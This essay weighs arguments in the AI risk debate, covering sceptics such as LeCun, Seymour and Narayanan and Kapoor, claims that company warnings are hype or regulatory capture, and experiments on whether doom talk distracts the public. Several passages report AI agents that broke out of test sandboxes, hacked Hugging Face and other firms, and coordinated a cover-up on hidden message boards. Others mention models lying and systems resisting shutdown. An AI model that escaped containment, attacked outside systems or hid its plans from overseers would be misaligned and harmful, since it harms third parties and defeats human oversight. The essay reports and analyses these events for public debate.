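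LeCun also has arguments that do not depend on language models being a dead end. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24. He said that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear, and that with proper standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. He added that companies can fine-tune language models, meaning train them a little further, so that they don't give dangerous answers. But in a Paris talk that Language Log transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design and gave language models as the example of systems made safe only by fine-tuning.

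He also said in Seoul that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. Software is a large exception, because banks, hospitals and power stations run on it.

An incident in the summer of 2026 tested the argument. In late July OpenAI reported that some of its agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been measuring the agents' hacking skills in a *sandbox*, a closed environment for testing. It then let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research study the incident. They worked for six days and produced a 91-page report, according to Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer. About 1,200 agents took part, according to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). They planned the attack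 and a cover-up on secret message boards they had built. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one.

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun says that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are totally preventable. He may well be right about the sandboxes, but that is a claim about the companies' competence, and it makes the danger small only if the companies will do better next time. LeCun also says that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity, which is a reason to worry more.

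The attack also shows that either language models have a good enough world model to plan a hack, or hacking doesn't require one. The second explanation is quite plausible, since a hacker works entirely with text and code and never has to predict what a stack of plates will do.

### Proofs and guesses

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and nobody has read it all (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library announced that they had full confidence in the proof (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

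This answers some sceptical arguments but not others. Salvaggio (2025) warned in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* that people mistake better presentation of language for better reasoning. That is a sensible warning about chatbots, whose polite and confident tone can make a poor answer look good, but it doesn't apply to the Riemann proof, because fluent style makes no difference to a proof checker. Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, describes language models as programs that return strings of text likely to satisfy a prompt. The description is fair, but it also fits the program that produced the Riemann proof, so it doesn't show how much such programs can do.

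Language models also give wrong answers confidently, and an accuracy score can hide this. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second declines 16 and answers 24 wrongly. Both have the same accuracy, but only the second misleads the people who rely on it. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, are among those who want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

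A language model that often guesses wrong can still find a proof, because a computer can check thousands of attempts and reject the failures. A hacker's program can also try thousands of passwords or flaws, and it is obvious when one works. But a doctor who reads a summary of a patient's notes often can't tell that a line is wrong without reading the notes. Unreliability is therefore a poor reason to be calm about cyberattacks, and it is the main danger in medicine.

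### Unreliable and dangerous

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, bases his position on that second kind of danger. In a 2022 article he argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall" because networks that learn statistical patterns don't reason dependably, and he wanted researchers to combine them with older methods that manipulate symbols by rule. In May 2023 he testified to the US Senate beside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and called for an agency to review AI systems before companies release them widely, much as the government reviews drugs. His two opinions are consistent if people will use unreliable systems for important things, and there is good evidence that they will. Branko Marcetic's Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) makes a similar case about war and health care, arguing that exaggerated claims have encouraged people to use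 systems that aren't ready.

Marcus's forecast about the technique has held up less well than his warning about its use. He called the Riemann result truly amazing, but argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He reasoned that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work, had arrived, it would not have needed the months of guidance that Alpöge gave Claude. That is a fair argument about AGI, but Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus would also agree that a system doesn't have to be an AGI to be dangerous.

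The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago, many of his colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved the Clay Millennium Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He complains that now that these things happen, people reply that nobody ever doubted them and name some new feat. He has a point, although a sceptic may decide in good faith that an old test measured the wrong thing. Chess, for example, once seemed to require general intelligence but turned out not to. Sceptics who drop an old test should announce a new one in advance and explain why it would count.

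In a December 2024 column, Casey Newton divided AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and this became a common way to sort them. He sided with the second group. He feared that the first group, with Marcus as a leading example, was so busy collecting the systems' mistakes that it would leave the public unprepared for what improved systems could do.

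Newton's labels don't fit Marcus, who thinks that much of what companies promise is fake but also that their products are dangerous, and who wants strict laws. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" doesn't fit them either. The labels combine two questions, how well the technique works and how much harm it will do, so they leave no place for someone who thinks that AI works badly and does great harm, or for LeCun, who thinks that it works well within limits and that people can make it safe. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, answered Newton with a much longer list of types of sceptic.

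These objections do not refute Newton's worry about the public. A person who reads every week about a chatbot's silly errors may be slow to believe that similar software can break into a company. A survey of readers could test this.

### Does a language model want anything?

A more philosophical argument is that language models have no goals. Richard Seymour (2026), in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, grants that researchers who fear extinction are sincere, though he thinks their warnings serve the companies. He argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat or a motion detector. He describes it as a fixed mathematical function that runs when someone uses it, with no inner life and no existence of its own between uses. People may speak of its goals because doing so helps them predict its output, which philosophers call taking the *intentional stance*.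 But on his view, such a goal is only a regularity that an observer has noticed, and can't cause anything.

Seymour argues that the fear of AI depends on forgetting that we only ascribe goals to machines. In the story that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, a system picks up a goal its makers never intended, which gives it reasons to adopt others, such as avoiding being switched off, keeping people from changing its aims, and gathering resources. Seymour thinks an ascribed goal can't generate new goals, because it was never a real cause.

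Seymour's thermostat is an awkward example for his argument. A thermostat stuck at 30 degrees will overheat a house without wanting anything, and the cause is a sensor and a stored number inside the device, whether or not anybody observes a regularity. A system also doesn't need an inner life to acquire subgoals. A chess program that learned by playing against itself will protect its queen because games in which it kept the queen usually went better. No programmer told it to value queens, and it has no feelings about them. Seymour would need to show that a system can't acquire aims such as staying switched on in the same way, and its lack of consciousness doesn't show that.

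His description also fits the network better than the products that companies build with it. The numbers in a trained network normally stay the same while people use it. But an agent is a network inside other software, which runs it repeatedly, saves its notes and feeds the results back to it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages on their boards, so a plan could outlast any one run of the model. "No active persistence over time" therefore roughly describes the technique, but not the system that carried out the attack.

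Seymour could reply, as LeCun does, that the agents were only pursuing a task that people had set them, which fits his view that any goals in a machine are human purposes. But nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on another company, and a system that pursues an assigned task by means its owners never approved is much of what safety researchers fear. Seymour's argument is stronger on the later steps of Bostrom's story. The agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out in *On the Loose* (2026), and their models kept running on the company's own machines.

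### Methods, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for calm doesn't depend on the limits of language models. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates progress in methods, such as better language models, from progress in products and from adoption. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide adoption into an early stage, when individuals try things out, and a later stage, when organisations and laws adapt. For instance, an AI code editor is a product, and people who use one to make simple apps for themselves are early adopters.

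Each stage takes its own time, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam for lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this tells us little about whether it can practise law, because the exam emphasizes knowledge of the subject and neglects skills that are harder to test on a computer. People also confuse a product's availability with its use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

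In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize some of the essay's admirers. Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, and they found this interest strange. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if the methods keep improving fast, so the quality of one new model is not evidence for or against their view. People who cite them as proof that language models have stopped improving have misread them. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that their argument also doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

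Narayanan and Kapoor infer from slow adoption that the danger is manageable, because they think AI does its good and harm when people deploy it, rather than when companies develop it, which gives everyone time to react. For most harms this is sensible. A program that ranks job applicants can't discriminate against anyone until an employer uses it. But the attack on Hugging Face took place during an internal test, before any customer was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test with a route to the internet is already a kind of use, and that ordinary security would have stopped the attack. They think people can control AI without first giving it the right values, and that such control doesn't look especially hard. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

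*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, concedes much of the argument about adoption but denies that it matters. It argues that slow adoption in offices and hospitals is evidence only about those places, and that a change that takes decades can still be unprecedented. Its most telling example is biological weapons. If a model makes it easier to design a dangerous pathogen, a small group can use that help without waiting for any institution to change how it works.

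The reply also tests two predictions in the essay, that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. On forecasting, it cites a Forecasting Research Institute estimate that the best human forecasters will lose their remaining lead by mid-2027. On persuasion, its main evidence is an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. This evidence is weaker because the prediction was about people acting against their own interests, and someone who changes her mind in a debate gives up nothing.

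### Odd chatbots and future catastrophe

People who fear catastrophe make the opposite leap when they infer a terrible future from a strange product. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It also seemed to threaten other users. Many people took this as an early sign that machines would one day turn against us. The outbursts largely stopped after Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, which suggests that very long conversations contributed a good deal to them. Anyone who treats Sydney as evidence about future systems has to assume that whatever caused its behaviour will survive better training and settings.

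*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes this leap when it discusses ChaosGPT, a 2023 program that an anonymous developer had instructed to be destructive and to wipe out humanity. The program posted on Twitter that people must be eliminated. The paper calls the experiment basically harmless, then asks the reader to imagine it with the abilities of AI in 2030. The experiment does show that somebody will give a machine that order. It doesn't help answer the questions that matter, which are whether a much more capable model would obey and whether its makers or other defenders could stop it.

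Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario describing a rapid rise of superintelligence, has somewhat better evidence. Prospect magazine quotes an interview in which he said that "we're catching our AIs lying", and that he was fairly sure the systems knew that what they told people was false. His claim covers more than one conversation with one product, but it still rests on the same premise, that the behaviour will survive better training.

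The hacking incidents of 2026 are better evidence than any of this, because agents from three companies broke into other people's systems. One firm's peculiar settings are therefore unlikely to explain the incidents, although the three companies may share a weak approach to containment. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is hard to interpret because nobody has measured the distance. The agents were numerous, persistent and well coordinated, but they had not shown that they could keep running once OpenAI tried to stop them, which a takeover would require.

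Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction for decades, at least states his premise. In remarks that Zvi (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The uranium is not yet fit for a bomb, but the same process may produce some that is.

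The premise is plausible for parts of AI research. Engineers can quickly measure whether a change makes a program run faster, much as Lean can check a proof. But they often can't tell whether an idea will work in a much larger model until they have trained one, which is slow and expensive. They also have no reliable test of whether a system will stay honest when nobody is watching. If Yudkowsky is right about what can be tested, AI's ability to build AI may improve faster than anyone's ability to check that the result is safe.

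## Are warnings from AI companies a sales pitch?

Yudkowsky has no AI product to sell, but some people who share his fear do. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the danger. Drug companies don't let their chemists say such things about drugs in development, so many people concluded that Anthropic must benefit from the warnings.

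Critics name three ways AI companies could gain from their warnings, often in the same sentence. The warnings may *advertise* the product, because a machine that could kill everybody sounds very capable. They may help the companies *capture* regulation, which means getting rules that serve them instead of restraining them. Or they may *distract* people from harm the companies are already doing.

A company could be guilty of advertising, regulatory capture or distraction without the other two, so each claim has to be checked separately. The advertising claim depends on whether customers and investors spend more after a warning. The capture claim depends on which laws the companies ask for and whom those laws would hurt. The distraction claim is harder to check, because it depends on what newspapers, legislators and charities would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

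### Fear as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", a phrase Seymour quotes in Jacobin. Belshaw explains the term in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, an ability Doctorow calls a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns the public that Meta can control minds is repeating Zuckerberg's pitch while disapproving of it.

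Vinsel's post *You're Doing It Wrong* addressed critics, who can spread hype unintentionally and without profiting from it. People have since applied the word "criti-hype" to the companies themselves. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), which first appeared on the site of the protest group Pull the Plug, describes criti-hype as exaggerated *self*-criticism that companies use to promote their technology. Jones is accusing the companies of acting with a purpose, which Vinsel's definition doesn't require, so the accusation needs separate evidence of that purpose.

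Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings help AI companies sell their technology, "intentional or not". He reasons that a technology able to wipe out civilization can surely manage somebody's email. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and he argues that companies that want to be among the most valuable in history need to be selling something immensely powerful. He also notes that the panic of 2026 resembles that of March 2023, when Elon Musk and others signed a letter calling for a pause, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the 2023 panic.

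In *Capitalist Unrealism*, Katch (2026) recalls a 1997 television sketch in which an evil scientist hosts a telethon to raise the ransom for not destroying the planet. He brings on a small boy to plead for his life and tells the camera that he does it all for the kids.

Still, if the warnings are a sales pitch, it is odd that the companies use so little fear in their advertising. Serazio has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports include efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The commercials he describes offer to organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. According to a passage by Doctorow, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), investors are told that AI will do people's jobs, and that employers will fire those people and split their salaries with the AI company. An investor who believes this doesn't also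 need to be told that AI could cause human extinction. That warning may even put investors off, since it gives governments a reason to close the business.

Seymour points out that talk of doom hasn't hurt the industry, but that doesn't show that warnings help sales. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the growth in investment has a simpler explanation. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and pictures, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, and they attribute the growth to ChatGPT, which attracted both the money and the worry. A better test would compare how investors respond to a warning with how they respond when a company demonstrates a new ability, but none of these writers has tried it.

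Some warnings are also made for legal reasons. Luccioni and LaCroix's examples of alarm include a headline reporting that Anthropic mentioned existential risks in a filing. A company that wants to sell shares lists whatever might ruin it, partly because investors can sue over a risk it left out. Its lawyers would therefore want the warning included even if it had no marketing value.

Seymour's version of the advertising argument explains more than Serazio's. He argues that people who think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone use that risk to justify building it, because if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will. This fear was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. On this account, a warning advertises one company over its competitors, even when everyone who gives it is sincere.

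But the listener also has to accept that somebody will build the technology anyway. Otherwise, the natural response to the warning is to stop everybody, including conscientious developers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar responded in roughly this way in September 2026, when they announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced research until the United States had strict safety rules.

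If the warnings make people overrate AI, they could cause harm whether or not anyone profits. Marcetic argues in Jacobin that overselling AI makes people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its wrong answers. This is a fair objection to careless warnings, but it applies better to the claim that today's chatbot is brilliant than to the claim that a future system might be dangerous, and a company can make either claim without the other.

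### Two kinds of capture

In the usual account of regulatory capture, a large company asks for strict rules because it can afford to obey them and its rivals can't. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year in audits and paperwork. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay that, but a start-up with ten employees would have to close. Luccioni and LaCroix warn that licences, costly compliance procedures and thresholds based on computing power could all favour the established laboratories, "depending on how such measures are designed".

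Whether a rule burdens small developers depends on its design. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That threshold spares small developers because only companies with very large budgets can train such models. Requiring a licence for every model, however small, would burden small developers. A reader can find out which kind of rule a company is asking for without knowing whether its chief executive is sincere.

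Timnit Gebru, who won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms and hype of AI, uses the phrase "regulatory capture" differently. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market their systems as all-knowing and superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". She says they also lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

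In the usual story the companies want more rules, while in Gebru's they want fewer. A company might pursue both, at different times or in different places, but evidence for one is usually evidence against the other. When OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, they behaved as Gebru would expect, rather than like firms hoping to burden their rivals with regulation. If a laboratory campaigned for compulsory licences, that would support the usual story and count against hers. People who say "regulatory capture" without specifying the rules can treat both support for regulation and opposition to it as proof.

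Luccioni and LaCroix describe how alarm can help companies avoid blame, which fits Gebru's version. They argue that after the attack on Hugging Face, talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failures seem like quirks of the machine, when people should have discussed them under the ordinary law of product safety and corporate responsibility. The argument is good, and LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes supports it. But it doesn't show that the agents were harmless, since OpenAI can be responsible for the failures even if the agents were dangerous.

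Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously also worry about regulatory capture. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo writes that people who want regulation to prevent an AI catastrophe haven't thought much about how capture might make one more likely. His view carries weight here because he is criticising his own side.

### The inverted panic

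Luccioni and LaCroix explain all these gains with one theory, which they borrow from the sociologist Stanley Cohen. In Cohen's account of a *moral panic*, the press exaggerates a small incident, public figures condemn some group as a threat to society, experts propose remedies, and the state introduces controls that remain after the panic ends. The group is usually marginal, and Cohen called such scapegoats "folk devils".

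They argue that the AI panic inverts this pattern. Cohen's moralists were outsiders to the thing they condemned, but the people spreading this panic are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies concerned. The folk devil is an imaginary, superhuman version of a commercial product rather than a group of people. The executives say their creation may destroy everyone, and at the same time ask for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build it before China does.

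The demands do look strange beside the warnings. But a reaction counts as a moral panic only if it far exceeds the harm, so anyone who uses the term has already decided how large the harm is. "Criti-hype" has the same problem, because a warning feeds hype only if it exaggerates. Luccioni and LaCroix therefore need a separate argument that the danger is small. Their description of who spreads the alarm also leaves out academics such as Bengio, who are the kind of outside expert Cohen described.

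### Alexander's replies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls the advertising, capture and distraction stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. His main evidence is a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He also cites Hinton and Bengio, and notes that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company.

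The survey is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. He slightly overstates the result with "just as worried", because he gives no figure for company staff who answered the same question. Hinton is also an awkward example of an independent expert, because he worked at Google until he left in 2023 to speak freely.

The experts are also less preoccupied with extinction than the survey might suggest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The two results are compatible, because someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of eventually ending humanity and still worry more about cyberattacks before 2030. But critics of the industry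 would recognise most of these experts' chief worries.

Alexander next argues that the people who now give the warnings were giving them before they had companies. In October 2013 Dario Amodei had a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the danger from superintelligence, and a 62-page record of it survives. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology business. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped rival laboratories would cooperate on safety instead of racing. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that the laboratories form a coalition and work with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

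A belief that Amodei held in 2013 can't have begun as marketing for a company he founded in 2021. This rules out the crudest form of the accusation, that executives made up the danger to sell software. It doesn't explain how loudly they talk about the danger, or when. Alexander himself observes that the companies' warnings have recently become more dire and now include proposals to slow AI progress together. This has happened while the companies prepare to sell shares. But the systems also became more alarming in that period, so the timing doesn't settle whether the warnings are a sales pitch. Hedley's story is evidence that Amodei is sincere, and equally good evidence that people at the top of OpenAI were thinking about money.

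He also lists people who gave warnings at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit for safety research, and later estimated about a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level.

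A warning that costs the speaker $2 million is better evidence of sincerity than a free one, because few people would pay that much to raise an alarm they didn't believe in. But the price shows only that the speaker believes the warning. Kokotajlo may still be wrong, and he formed his opinion among colleagues who thought much as he did. His sacrifice is also weak evidence about the people who stayed. Similarly, what Coxon gave up doesn't show why Anthropic allowed Hubinger to agree with him in public.

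The promise Kokotajlo refused to sign is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies' warnings are advertising. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements stopped employees from alerting regulators to risks. A company that thought warnings of doom were good publicity would have no reason to stop its staff from giving them. A critic could answer that OpenAI wanted to publicise distant dangers while it hid near ones. The complaint is relevant evidence for that suspicion, but confirming it would take documents that show what OpenAI suppressed.

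Finally, Alexander says that if these plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb". One reason, which Swoboda and colleagues give, is that a company that frightens politicians about the future is likely to get more regulation now. The bill that Sanders and Casar announced is an extreme example. However, companies do adopt foolish plans, and such a plan may have looked clever two years before a senator proposed a ban.

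Most of Alexander's evidence is about whether people mean what they say, which is only part of the accusation. Seymour grants that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and Serazio thinks a warning can be alarmist and advertising at once. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar case in 1983. Baptists in the American South wanted shops to stop selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the same law because it sent them customers. The bootleggers could profit even though the Baptists were sincere. In the AI industry, people who sincerely warn about risk may work at the same company as people who profit from the warnings, and Amodei could be both.

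Alexander has refuted the claim, made by some commentators, that the warnings are a conspiracy, but he hasn't shown that they don't benefit the companies. Critics can't conclude that the warnings are false just because the companies benefit from them.

### Wolves

People on the left also disagree about this. After Coxon's resignation, Seymour wrote on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and that the industry had used it as a public relations game for more than a decade. Phillips (2026) replies with Aesop's "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, which Jacobin published the same month as Seymour's essay. In the fable, a wolf does come in the end, and by then the boy's false alarms mean that nobody believes him, so the moral is not that there are no wolves.

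Phillips concedes that it is reasonable to suspect hype from an industry that also promoted cryptocurrency and the Metaverse. He lists earlier prophecies of doom that came to nothing, including overpopulation, the "grey goo" of runaway nanotechnology, and black holes created by a particle accelerator. He also lists the Y2K computer bug, which is a poor example because programmers spent years fixing it. But he insists that a plausible story about motives can't replace looking at the evidence, and that many who want stronger precautions have no stake in the industry. He cites independent academics and whistleblowers, the UK's AI Security Institute, and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of a risk to the banking system.

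These are better witnesses than the chief executives, but they aren't quite claiming what Seymour denies. Bailey is worried about banks. Phillips says a reader needn't find extinction especially plausible to accept that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics allow. Seymour's essay mainly attacks the story in which a machine acquires its own aims and gets rid of us. Someone could agree with Seymour that this story is a fantasy and with Phillips that the next hacking incident might bring down a bank.

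Jones is in roughly that position. He accuses the companies of criti-hype and thinks their calls for regulation may be attempts at regulatory capture, but he also says that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack essential infrastructure. He complains that inflated and suspiciously round numbers make the public doubt the real risks. Jones and Phillips took their titles from the same fable, and both believe the danger is real, but they are angry with different people.

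Phillips also quotes the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson, who asked a more useful question: how would AI kill literally everyone? Jones objects that Coxon gave little detail on this.

### Five headlines and a questionnaire

The distraction accusation is the only one of the three that anyone has tested by experiment. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI in war while executives grow very rich. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a similar complaint in a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

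The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens in readers' minds. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi *preregistered* all three, meaning they filed their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose afterwards which questions to have asked.

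Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how great the impact would be if they happened.

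The headlines about extinction did what one would expect to fears of extinction. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of the immediate harms should have fallen. The changes, compared with the control group, were these:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted *p* |
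|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

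The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, enough for a few to look significant by chance.

Six of the seven changes go against the distraction theory, though only one of those six is clearly more than chance. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, fits the theory but just misses the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. The drop is about a twentieth of the scale, and it disappeared in the third experiment, which had more people. A supporter of the theory could fairly say that this borderline result deserves another look, but it is weak evidence.

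People in the third experiment also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

Hoes had no wish to defend people who warn of AI doom. When she announced the result on social media, she referred to "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* criticizes her for this, but notes that any bias she had ran against her own finding.

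The paper's title is still broader than its experiments. The participants read five headlines and answered a questionnaire, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. More importantly, someone can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a newspaper has one front page, a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on one thing can't spend it on another. Institutions might well be distracted even if the participants weren't. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise treats the result as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but leaves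 open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. If they are right, talk of extinction is a poor way either to distract the public or to alert it. Brian Merchant, a critic of the industry, flatly denies that AI will exterminate anyone. But in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), he suggests that the fear may help to fuel the movement against big technology companies rather than distract from it.

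### Hearings and grants

There are no experiments on legislators and funders, so the argument has to rely on what they have done. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the accusation as two premises and a conclusion, so that it can be checked. The first premise is that talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harm that AI does today. Together the premises imply that talk about existential risk distracts from present harm, so a critic of the argument must dispute at least one of them.

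For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They agree that executives are prominent in policy debates, but think they would be anyway, because rich industries usually are. Tobacco and energy companies gained a place in those debates by playing down risks. On the claim that talk of extinction steers discussion towards the future, they point out that Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically false pictures, as companies do when present failures damage their brand.

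Their best evidence is about politicians. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order covered discrimination, fraud and lost jobs as well as advanced models. Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

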